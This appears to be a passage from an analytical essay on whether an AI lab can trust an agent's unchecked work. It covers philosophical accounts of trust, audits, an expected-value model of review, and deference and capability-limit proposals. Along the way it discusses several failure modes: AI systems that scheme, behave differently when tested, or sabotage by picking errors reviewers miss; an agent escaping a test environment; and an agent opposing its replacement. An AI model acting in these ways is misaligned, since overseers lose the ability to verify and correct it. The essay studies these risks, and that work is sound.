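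Research on models' internal activity provides more direct evidence. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' example of the forbidden macro, a reading of the model's activity suggested that it intended its false statement to mislead a grader. If the reading was accurate, the model wrote something different from what it represented as true, much as a liar says something she doesn't believe. Some philosophers would call an internal state a belief if it tracks the facts and guides behaviour. Others think belief requires consciousness or a much richer mental life. Pritchard's argument requires this question to be settled, but it remains open.

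Thinking of an AI agent as a thermometer might also lead a laboratory to put too much weight on the agent's test results. Some models, unlike thermometers, behave differently when they detect a test.

Even if models have beliefs, thick trust in them may be misplaced, because it requires that they can be held responsible for their work, not just that they can answer questions about it. A colleague who gives a false explanation may lose her job or her friends, and she knows this when she speaks. Developers can retrain an agent that gives a false explanation, but it is doubtful that this counts as holding it responsible. Koskinen's point about responsibility could therefore hold even if Pritchard is wrong about belief.

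### Usually right but easily wrong

People expect parachutes to open without expecting them to have beliefs. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He calls it reliable because it usually works, but unsafe because it could easily have failed. He argues that both trust and knowledge require safety.

Pritchard illustrates knowledge with a lottery ticket. If players pick six numbers from 49, the chance of matching all six is about 1 in 14 million, so someone who concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost will almost certainly be right. But in Pritchard's view she does not know it has lost, because she could have been wrong had the balls fallen only slightly differently. She can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes such care that it could not easily print the wrong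 numbers. This could hold even if newspapers make mistakes more often than once in 14 million times.

Generative AI, he argues, is like the faulty parachute. It usually gives true answers because it has learned to imitate experts, but it is indifferent to truth, so it also invents facts and references in surprising ways. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) reach a similar conclusion about a doctor who uses an opaque AI system. From the doctor's perspective, his beliefs could easily be false despite his evidence that the system is reliable. By contrast, Robertson (2025) argues in *AI, Trust and Reliability* that people can appropriately trust a system nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis for that trust.

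Pritchard's parachute example does not separate safety from probability very well. A 1 in 100 chance of death is intolerable whatever its cause. Pritchard says parachutists carry a reserve because it keeps failure from happening easily, not because the main parachute is unreliable. But if each parachute independently fails once in 100 jumps, both will fail only once in 10,000, so the reserve also makes death much less probable.

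Two parachutes may each have failed once in 100,000 jumps even though one of them barely opens every time. People would have good reason to prefer the other, because a little damp or a hurried packer might make the fragile one fail far more often. Its record is therefore a poor guide to jumps in new conditions. A laboratory should worry about fragility in AI systems for the same reason. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI system in the story was not called Claude, and nobody could have predicted that from its record under the name Claude. Engineers can look for fragility by rewording requests and changing details that should not matter, but they will test only the changes they think of.

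Pritchard also treats generative AI as a single source, but how easily it goes wrong depends on the question. A system that invents references to obscure papers may be very unlikely to misstate the boiling point of water. Denying that anyone could learn the boiling point from it would be like refusing to believe a friend about her own address because she is bad at remembering dates.

He allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they check what it tells them, but only some checks make a belief safe by his definition. When Lean's kernel accepts the agent's theorem, the engineers' belief is safe, because the kernel would almost certainly have rejected a faulty proof. When they accept an unexamined code change because a random sample of 300 others was clean, their belief is not safe, because they would have accepted the change even if it were faulty. The sample is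 evidence that the agent is usually right, but it doesn't guard against an error in this particular change. For the advice about a successor, the engineers have neither such a sample nor a safeguard against error.

### Trusting a rope

Some philosophers think people can trust machines. In Koskinen's summary, Philip Nickel holds that to trust something is to believe that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. A laboratory that has paid for a coding agent may feel entitled to code that runs, and can trust the agent in this limited sense without assuming it has any goodwill.

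In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a kind of trust that people can have even in a climbing rope or the ground, which is a disposition to rely on something without questioning whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but keeps testing it, while on firm ground the same person walks along thinking of other things. People have limited attention, so they have to trust many things in this way. When one of these things fails, people may feel betrayed, much as they do when their own memory fails them, because the thing they trusted had become part of how they think and act.

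Nguyen denies that trusting an object always means trusting the people who made it. People trust the ground, which nobody made, and a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope needs to know how people have used it since it left the factory. The makers of machine-learning systems also may not understand them.

A busy engineer who reads the agent's first hundred changes closely and approves the next thousand with little scrutiny has come to trust it in Nguyen's sense, perhaps without deciding to. Koskinen points out that having this attitude toward an instrument is separate from being justified in relying on it, and that a responsible scientist needs good reasons before she stops questioning it.

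Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller use "quasi-trust" to describe the attitude of someone who thinks an instrument ought to work, rather than merely predicting that it will. On this view, the engineers could complain that the agent should have mentioned a danger, as they might complain that a smoke alarm should have gone off, without accusing the agent of disloyalty. Koskinen reports that Freiman and Miller distinguish quasi-trust from the moral trust researchers have in one another.

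These accounts explain how people talk about machines, but they don't give the laboratory any new reason to expect good advice. Thick trust in a colleague does, since she may have a conscience or fear disgrace. With the agent, the engineers have to look for such reasons in tests or in the people behind it.

### Trust in developers and auditors

On a common view, people who cross a bridge are really trusting the engineers who built it. Peters thinks something similar can work for AI, with developers constraining their systems and independent auditors checking that they have done so. He also worries that Koskinen's argument could let developers disclaim responsibility for a system on the grounds that nobody understands it. In her reply, as quoted by Peters, Koskinen says developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for making tools for which they cannot take informed responsibility.

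Developers can answer much better for their own conduct than for their models' conduct. A company can truthfully say that it ran certain tests, reported every failure and kept the tests out of training, and others can hold it to these statements. Bridge engineers can vouch for their work in the same way, but they can also calculate the load a bridge will bear, whereas no developer can calculate what a successor model will do.

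Outsiders need a way to check whether a developer's statements are true. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that those who act for people with a stake in a system, including the public, cannot simply assume that its results are correct. Few members of the public could investigate an AI company themselves, so in practice the public depends on auditors.

Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits move trust to the auditors without removing the need for it. Auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's procedures for controlling it, and organisations learn to produce records that are easy to audit. An auditor might confirm that an AI laboratory held every review its safety policy requires and still not know whether any of the reviewers understood the AI agent's work.

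In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill argued that a guarantee is useful only if it leads back to a source people have reason to trust, and that adding guarantees does not help if none of them does. She also warned that professionals who have to meet numerical targets may end up serving the targets. Her remedy was scrutiny by independent people with enough time and experience to judge the work, but such people may be hard to find for the most capable AI systems.

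A government could require every large AI developer to undergo an independent audit each year. The public could then believe the auditors instead of the developer, but would need reasons to think the auditors were competent and independent. If a developer released several new models a year, an annual audit might also reveal more about the company's habits than about its latest model.

Auditors and outside evaluators depend on what a developer's staff tell them. Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher who has been talking to an outside evaluator. The developer says she broke its rules on sensitive information, but she says it punished her for raising a safety problem.

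An outsider who has only these two statements cannot tell who is right. If the company is right, it dismissed someone who mishandled information it needed to protect. If the researcher is right, her colleagues may now hesitate to tell evaluators about a problem, and a clean report will be weaker evidence than it seems. They might hesitate even if the company is right, because some of them may not believe its account.

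Whoever is right, the company and the researcher can answer for what they did. A court can question them under oath, and they can lose money or their reputations if they have misled people. It therefore makes sense to place thick trust in them, or to distrust them, in a way that it probably does not for the laboratory's agent. But people can vouch only for what they know, and even a completely honest developer, examined by an equally honest auditor, could not tell the laboratory whether the agent's advice about its successor is right.

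## Deciding to hand over work that no one can check

The engineers may have to act on the agent's work even when no developer or auditor can tell them whether it is right. Whether this is reasonable depends on how far they trust the agent, how much a good result would help them, and how much harm a bad one would do.

### The value of an unchecked output

Suppose a laboratory gains B from an output if it is good and loses L if it is bad, and the output is bad with probability p. Rejecting the output brings neither gain nor loss. Accepting it unchecked brings (1 − p)B − pL on average, so the laboratory should accept it unchecked only if (1 − p)B exceeds pL.

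If B is 100, L is 10,000 and p is 2 percent, the average result of accepting is 98 − 200 = −102, even though the agent is right 98 times in 100. Because the loss from a mistake is a hundred times the gain from a success, the laboratory gains on average only if the agent's error rate is below about 1 percent.

Now add a check that costs c, catches a share k of the bad outputs and never rejects a good one. The average result becomes (1 − p)B − p(1 − k)L − c. If the check costs 10, the figures are:

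| What the laboratory does | Gain from good outputs | Loss from bad outputs it accepts | Cost of checking | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts unchecked | 98 | 200 | 0 | −102 |
| Checks, catching 90% of bad outputs | 98 | 20 | 10 | +68 |
| Checks, catching 50% of bad outputs | 98 | 100 | 10 | −12 |

The laboratory breaks even when k is 56 percent. It no longer has to believe that the agent is right more than 99 percent of the time, but it does have to believe that its reviewers catch more than 56 percent of the agent's real mistakes.

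The laboratory can't learn k from the agent's outputs, because a mistake that reviewers miss looks to them like good work. It can estimate k by planting errors, but only if they resemble the real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of planted errors, but half of the agent's real mistakes are ones that nobody at the laboratory would recognise. Then k is 45 percent, and the average result is −22 rather than the +68 estimated from the planted errors. An agent that wanted to mislead the laboratory would choose the mistakes that reviewers were worst at finding, so k could be even lower for sabotage than for honest error.

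### Losses that nobody can undo

Averages are a good guide when the laboratory can absorb its losses. With a check that catches 90 percent of bad outputs, the laboratory accepts a bad output about once in every 500 outputs. Over 1,000 outputs, it has an 86 percent chance of accepting at least one bad one, but it can expect to finish 68,000 ahead. If the first bad output would destroy the laboratory or do irreparable harm to everyone else, there may be no later gains to offset the loss.

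A larger L also requires a much better check. If L is 1,000,000 and the other figures stay the same, the laboratory breaks even only when its reviewers catch 99.56 percent of bad outputs. To establish that rate with 95 percent confidence, they would have to catch about 680 planted errors in a row, and the planted errors would still have to resemble the real ones.

Irreversible decisions also end the chance to decide later with better information. Suppose the laboratory has only the check that catches half of bad outputs, but expects to have the better one in a year, and the delay would reduce the value by 30. Accepting now is worth −12 and waiting is worth 68 − 30 = 38. Even if accepting now were worth +20, the laboratory would do better to wait.

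So far rejection has had a value of 0. If a careless competitor will act while the laboratory hesitates, rejection might have a value of −50, and then accepting at −12 is the better choice. If rejection has a value of −200, even accepting unchecked at −102 is better. People could therefore have a reason to hand work to a system they do not think trustworthy enough. The reasoning is valid, but the result depends almost entirely on how harmful rejection would be, which is very hard to estimate and easy to exaggerate. Every laboratory can also reason this way about the others, and each one that hurries makes waiting more harmful for the rest.

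### The case for deferring to AI systems

The most detailed proposal for handing over work of this kind is Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny wrote in February 2026. They use "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better-aligned successors, make the strategic decisions, and manage outside risks such as those from rival AI projects. People would still make the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. The systems would have to obey a chosen group of people, be honest with them, and let them change the systems' instructions.

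Greenblatt and Stastny expect pressure to defer for two reasons. Companies that keep people involved in every decision will fall behind those that don't. And "control", their word for precautions that would work even if the AI system were hostile, will stop being feasible once systems are capable enough. They think deference is probably the best plan available if developers are in a great hurry and cannot get more time, but they don't recommend it as the best plan in general. They say in the same post that rushing it "poses huge risks".

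Deference goes well, in their view, only if the systems meet several conditions:

- They are not scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while secretly pursuing others.
- They really try to do a good job on long, messy tasks that nobody can check.
- They are competent at such tasks, including safety research and strategy.
- They have good judgement on questions where feedback is poor or never comes.

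The standard they suggest is that the result should be about as acceptable as if a varied group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers had done the work. The AI would have to meet this standard over a long project. They imagine thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, the equivalent of a decade or two of human effort, with almost nobody able to follow the work.

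Greenblatt and Stastny also recommend deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are probably more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. A system only as capable as a top human expert could already work more than 30 times as fast, so speed is a poor reason to hand over to a stronger one. They worry that companies will instead keep building more powerful systems and put off the handover, because "handing over" sounds more frightening than "building a better model".

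The handover can be partial. A laboratory might defer on software and experiments while people keep making strategic decisions, or it might keep strong precautions on some tasks and drop them on others. Redwood Research expects partial deference to be important well before anyone defers completely. It suits the running example because the engineers have far better evidence about the agent's code than about its advice. But it protects people only on the tasks they keep. If they reserve the final strategic decision but rely on the agent to describe the options, a flaw in its account can mislead them almost as badly as if it had made the decision. Greenblatt and Stastny concede that keeping such decisions while taking the AI systems' advice might not notably lower the requirements for safe deference.

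### Systems that improve their successors

The hope is that if the first systems are good enough, even if imperfect, they will make their successors more trustworthy, and those will do the same for theirs. Greenblatt and Stastny call this the "Basin of Good Deference", because a ball that starts inside a basin rolls towards the middle.

How much this could help depends on whether the risk falls or rises from one generation to the next. Suppose the first system has a 2 percent chance of producing a successor that goes badly wrong, and the process continues for 20 generations:

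| What happens to the risk at each generation | Chance that something goes badly wrong |
|---|---|
| It halves | about 4% |
| It stays at 2% | about 33% |
| It grows by a fifth | about 99% |

All three chains begin with equally reliable systems, so a laboratory could test the first system thoroughly and still not know which chain it had started. It would also need to know how good the system is at making other systems trustworthy, and people cannot check the results of that task well. Time pressure makes this harder, because each generation has to improve its successor's judgement as quickly as it improves the successor's abilities.

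Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to get into. They tentatively guess that well-chosen systems would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks, given about a month's lead over competitors. This guess applies only if the hardest part, choosing the systems well, has already been done.

### What the proposal assumes

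In the post, Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume that somebody else has ruled out scheming and other problems that would make tests misleading, such as people tampering with the training data or a system behaving differently because it knows it is in a test. They are open about this, and say that for a careful developer with months to spare, most of the remaining risk would probably come from scheming.

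This is a large assumption, because leading models often recognise tests, and tools for reading their internal activity often miss a planted motive. A laboratory that used the proposal today would have to supply the missing part itself.

The post proposes tests for the remaining problems. Developers could ask a system to reproduce findings that research organisations have never published, or have it start from scratch in a field people already understand, with the relevant results removed from its training data. They could train it with weak human feedback, measure how much worse it behaves, and then estimate how far their best feedback might also fall short. They could also run a trial a fifth as long as the real job. These are good ideas for finding out whether skill and care carry over to tasks nobody can check. But judging a project that would take people several years may take months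 or years, and Greenblatt and Stastny say they are very uncertain how to turn the results into a probability that deference would go well.

There are also political obstacles. An honest and perceptive system might criticize a company for being reckless, which gives the company a reason to train the honesty away. The company might also ask the system for advice but ignore any advice to slow down.

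Greenblatt and Stastny use an "indifference point" rather than a fixed standard. At this point, deferring looks just as good as the alternatives. The alternatives get worse as time runs out, so the point may come while deferring is still extremely risky. They write that in an emergency it could make sense to defer even to systems that are probably scheming. This is the earlier calculation with rejection assumed to be very harmful, and it has the same weakness. They treat an outside threat as a deadline, but a rival might suffer a setback, or governments might agree to slow down. A catastrophe caused by an early handover would remove those chances as well.

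### Passing the buck

A year earlier, in February 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer defended a similar plan under the name "passing the buck". His bar is lower in one respect, because he asks only whether handing over would be at least as safe as keeping people in charge, not how safe it would be in absolute terms. People leak secrets, make mistakes and collude, so keeping them involved is not automatically safer.

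He also argues that a laboratory may hand over work without deciding to. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day and one person has to approve each task, an eight-hour shift allows less than three seconds per task. That person is formally in charge of 40,000 hours of work, but in practice the agents are in charge. One can therefore judge whether a laboratory has deferred to its agents by asking what its reviewers could have noticed.

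Clymer mainly argues that if a system is as capable as human experts, behaves well in tests and is not faking its good behaviour, it will probably continue to behave well after the handover. The system can then extend the testing to harder tasks in small steps. For further protection, he suggests having AI systems monitor one another automatically and giving them incentives to report misconduct. He compares the monitoring to a dictatorship in which almost everyone hates the dictator but nobody can organise a revolt. Nicolae Ceaușescu held power in Romania for years in roughly this way before he fell, and Clymer offers the arrangement only as a temporary defence.

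The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, asked how people who cannot tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could train a system to give them good ones. He imagined a foundation that holds an essay contest to find mistakes in its own views, but its judges always pick a reassuring essay. An AI system trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them. Clymer replied that people can judge how a system changes its mind in response to evidence, even when they can't judge its conclusions. He argued that if the system revises its views as the most reasonable people do, its overseers can let it reason for much longer than they could themselves.

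This reply is partly convincing. The engineers could give the agent solved problems, present the evidence in the order researchers found it, and check whether the agent revised its conclusions at sensible points. But the test would be less informative if the agent had already learned the answers, and good habits on solved problems may not carry over to unsolved ones.

Another critic gave the example of a kind and well-behaved musician put in charge of a national economy. The musician may ruin it without ever having faked kindness, because running an economy takes skills that music never tested. Greenblatt made a similar criticism of Clymer's plan, arguing that ruling out faking isn't enough unless the system also tries hard, and competently, on the confusing parts of the job. Clymer leaves open how to test for good judgement. Greenblatt's own proposal with Stastny concentrates on that gap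 but leaves open how to rule out deceit, so the two plans complement each other more than they compete.

Critics also asked what a developer should do if it finds that a system is scheming, since training against the signs may only teach the system to hide them. Clymer agreed that this was tricky and hoped to check the result with a second detection method that was not used in training.

A further problem with Greenblatt and Stastny's standard is that human experts disagree about AI safety as strongly as they do about any subject. Greenblatt and Stastny answer that systems could combine several ways of reasoning, and that human researchers doing the work would face the same difficulty. A critic responded that experts usually act on their own views rather than on a blend of their colleagues' views, and that a system modelled on them might do the same. Greenblatt and Stastny's comparison with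 human researchers is fair, but it does not establish that either the systems or the researchers would get the decision right.

### Keeping the work within reach of people

A laboratory that finds all this too risky can refuse to use work it cannot check. It can accept theorems with formal proofs and code with narrow specifications, and ask for everything else in a form that people can examine. It then needs to trust little more than its checks, but it gives up most of the analysis and nearly all of the advice, perhaps including a warning that no person would have thought of. How much this loss matters depends on its competitors. A laboratory that fell far behind them might lose any influence over how others build such systems.

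The laboratory could instead use the unchecked work but leave irreversible decisions to people. Its agents could choose which experiments to run, for example, while only people could approve the training of a more capable system. This takes little extra work, and it at least prevents an agent from causing the worst losses without anyone's consent. It works well if there are few such decisions and people have months to study each one. It also requires the laboratory to recognise which decisions are irreversible. For example, an agent that makes a thousand small changes to the monitoring software may commit the laboratory to a course that nobody approved.

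### Limiting capability until safeguards are ready

The remaining alternative is to delay building systems whose mistakes would be catastrophic. In 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever doubted that anyone could do this. They wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might take something like a global surveillance regime.

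By November 2026 two of the three, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, were calling for limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future.

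Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sealed test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage, because a careful company would no longer be the only one to wait.

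The companies would need a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the word that comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called the pretraining loss, which falls as models get better.

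The measure is simple and hard to dispute, but OpenAI's models could reach a limit based on it much sooner than the earlier trend suggested. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A limit set 0.1 below the current level would have been about four and a half years away at the old pace. At the new pace it is less than eight months away, which leaves very little time to develop and test a safeguard.

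Perplexity also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In those years the company's models improved greatly through later stages of training and learning to reason before answering. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would not have prevented any of that progress. Different companies also divide text into different units and use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, particularly for following one company's models over time.

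In reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that the industry must avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, and says he is eager to work on shared measures. But he objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That shift would be especially bad for oversight, since learning from rewards teaches a model to exploit its judges. These objections count against using perplexity alone, but they don't rule out a limit.

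In terms of the earlier calculation, a limit keeps L down while people work on raising k. This is a great advantage over deference, under which people must rely on k when L is already very large. But a limit still requires verification. Someone has to judge from evidence about weaker systems whether the safeguards are adequate for the next one, and an agreement to wait is only as reliable as the companies' ability to confirm that the others are waiting.

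Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a much longer delay. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to put off superintelligence until 2040. The group does not think people can prevent it altogether, but thinks they can slow it enough for the world to prepare. If the laboratory could count on such a delay, the strongest argument for a hurried handover would disappear.

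### A public dispute about handing over decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of the AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do this and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, defended keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Altman had made similar comments in August, and TechRadar took them to be about Amodei in *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*.

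Amodei rejected this account of his views. Newsweek quoted him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful. A passenger in a self-driving car hands over life-and-death decisions, but the task is narrow, other people can count the crashes, and a regulator can take the cars off the road. Whether the passenger should do so depends mostly on p and L. Whether AI should govern also depends on who has the right to decide, which an excellent track record would not settle.

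Asking an AI system for advice on training its successor falls between handing over a task and handing over control. Giving the advice is a task, and the laboratory can ignore the result. But if the engineers always follow the advice, and the successor then advises them on its own successor, they may give up control one task at a time without ever deciding to.

### The advice about the successor

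For its decision about the successor, the laboratory has several options, each of which depends on different assumptions:

| What the laboratory could do | What it would have to assume |
|---|---|
| Follow the agent's advice unchecked | The agent is candid and judges successors as well as it judges code |
| Review the advice and let people decide | Reviewers would notice most serious mistakes, including any that the agent wanted them to miss |
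| Defer on the research but not on the final decision | People can decide well from the agent's account of research they have not followed |
| Use only the parts that people can check | Those parts are enough for a good decision |
| Wait until safeguards reach an agreed standard | The standard reflects the real danger, and competitors wait too |

The laboratory can combine some of these. It might let the agent do the research, check whatever it can, and have people decide under a limit that other companies also observe. It then relies somewhat less on any single assumption being true. If reviewers miss a flaw in the advice, for instance, the limit may still keep the successor too weak to do irreparable harm.

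How much evidence the laboratory asks for should also depend on what the agent recommends. Mistakenly deciding not to train only causes a delay, because the engineers can change their minds next year, whereas a mistaken decision to go ahead may be permanent. Unless delay is very dangerous, they can therefore reasonably accept advice against training on much weaker evidence than advice to go ahead.

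The engineers have reason to doubt a "no", since an agent that wanted to avoid being replaced would give the same answer. But they can ask the agent what danger it foresees and look for signs of that danger in smaller models. A "yes" gives them less to investigate, because it amounts to a claim that nothing will go seriously wrong. If their only reason to believe it is the agent's good record on other work, they would be risking an unlimited loss on a value of k they have never measured.
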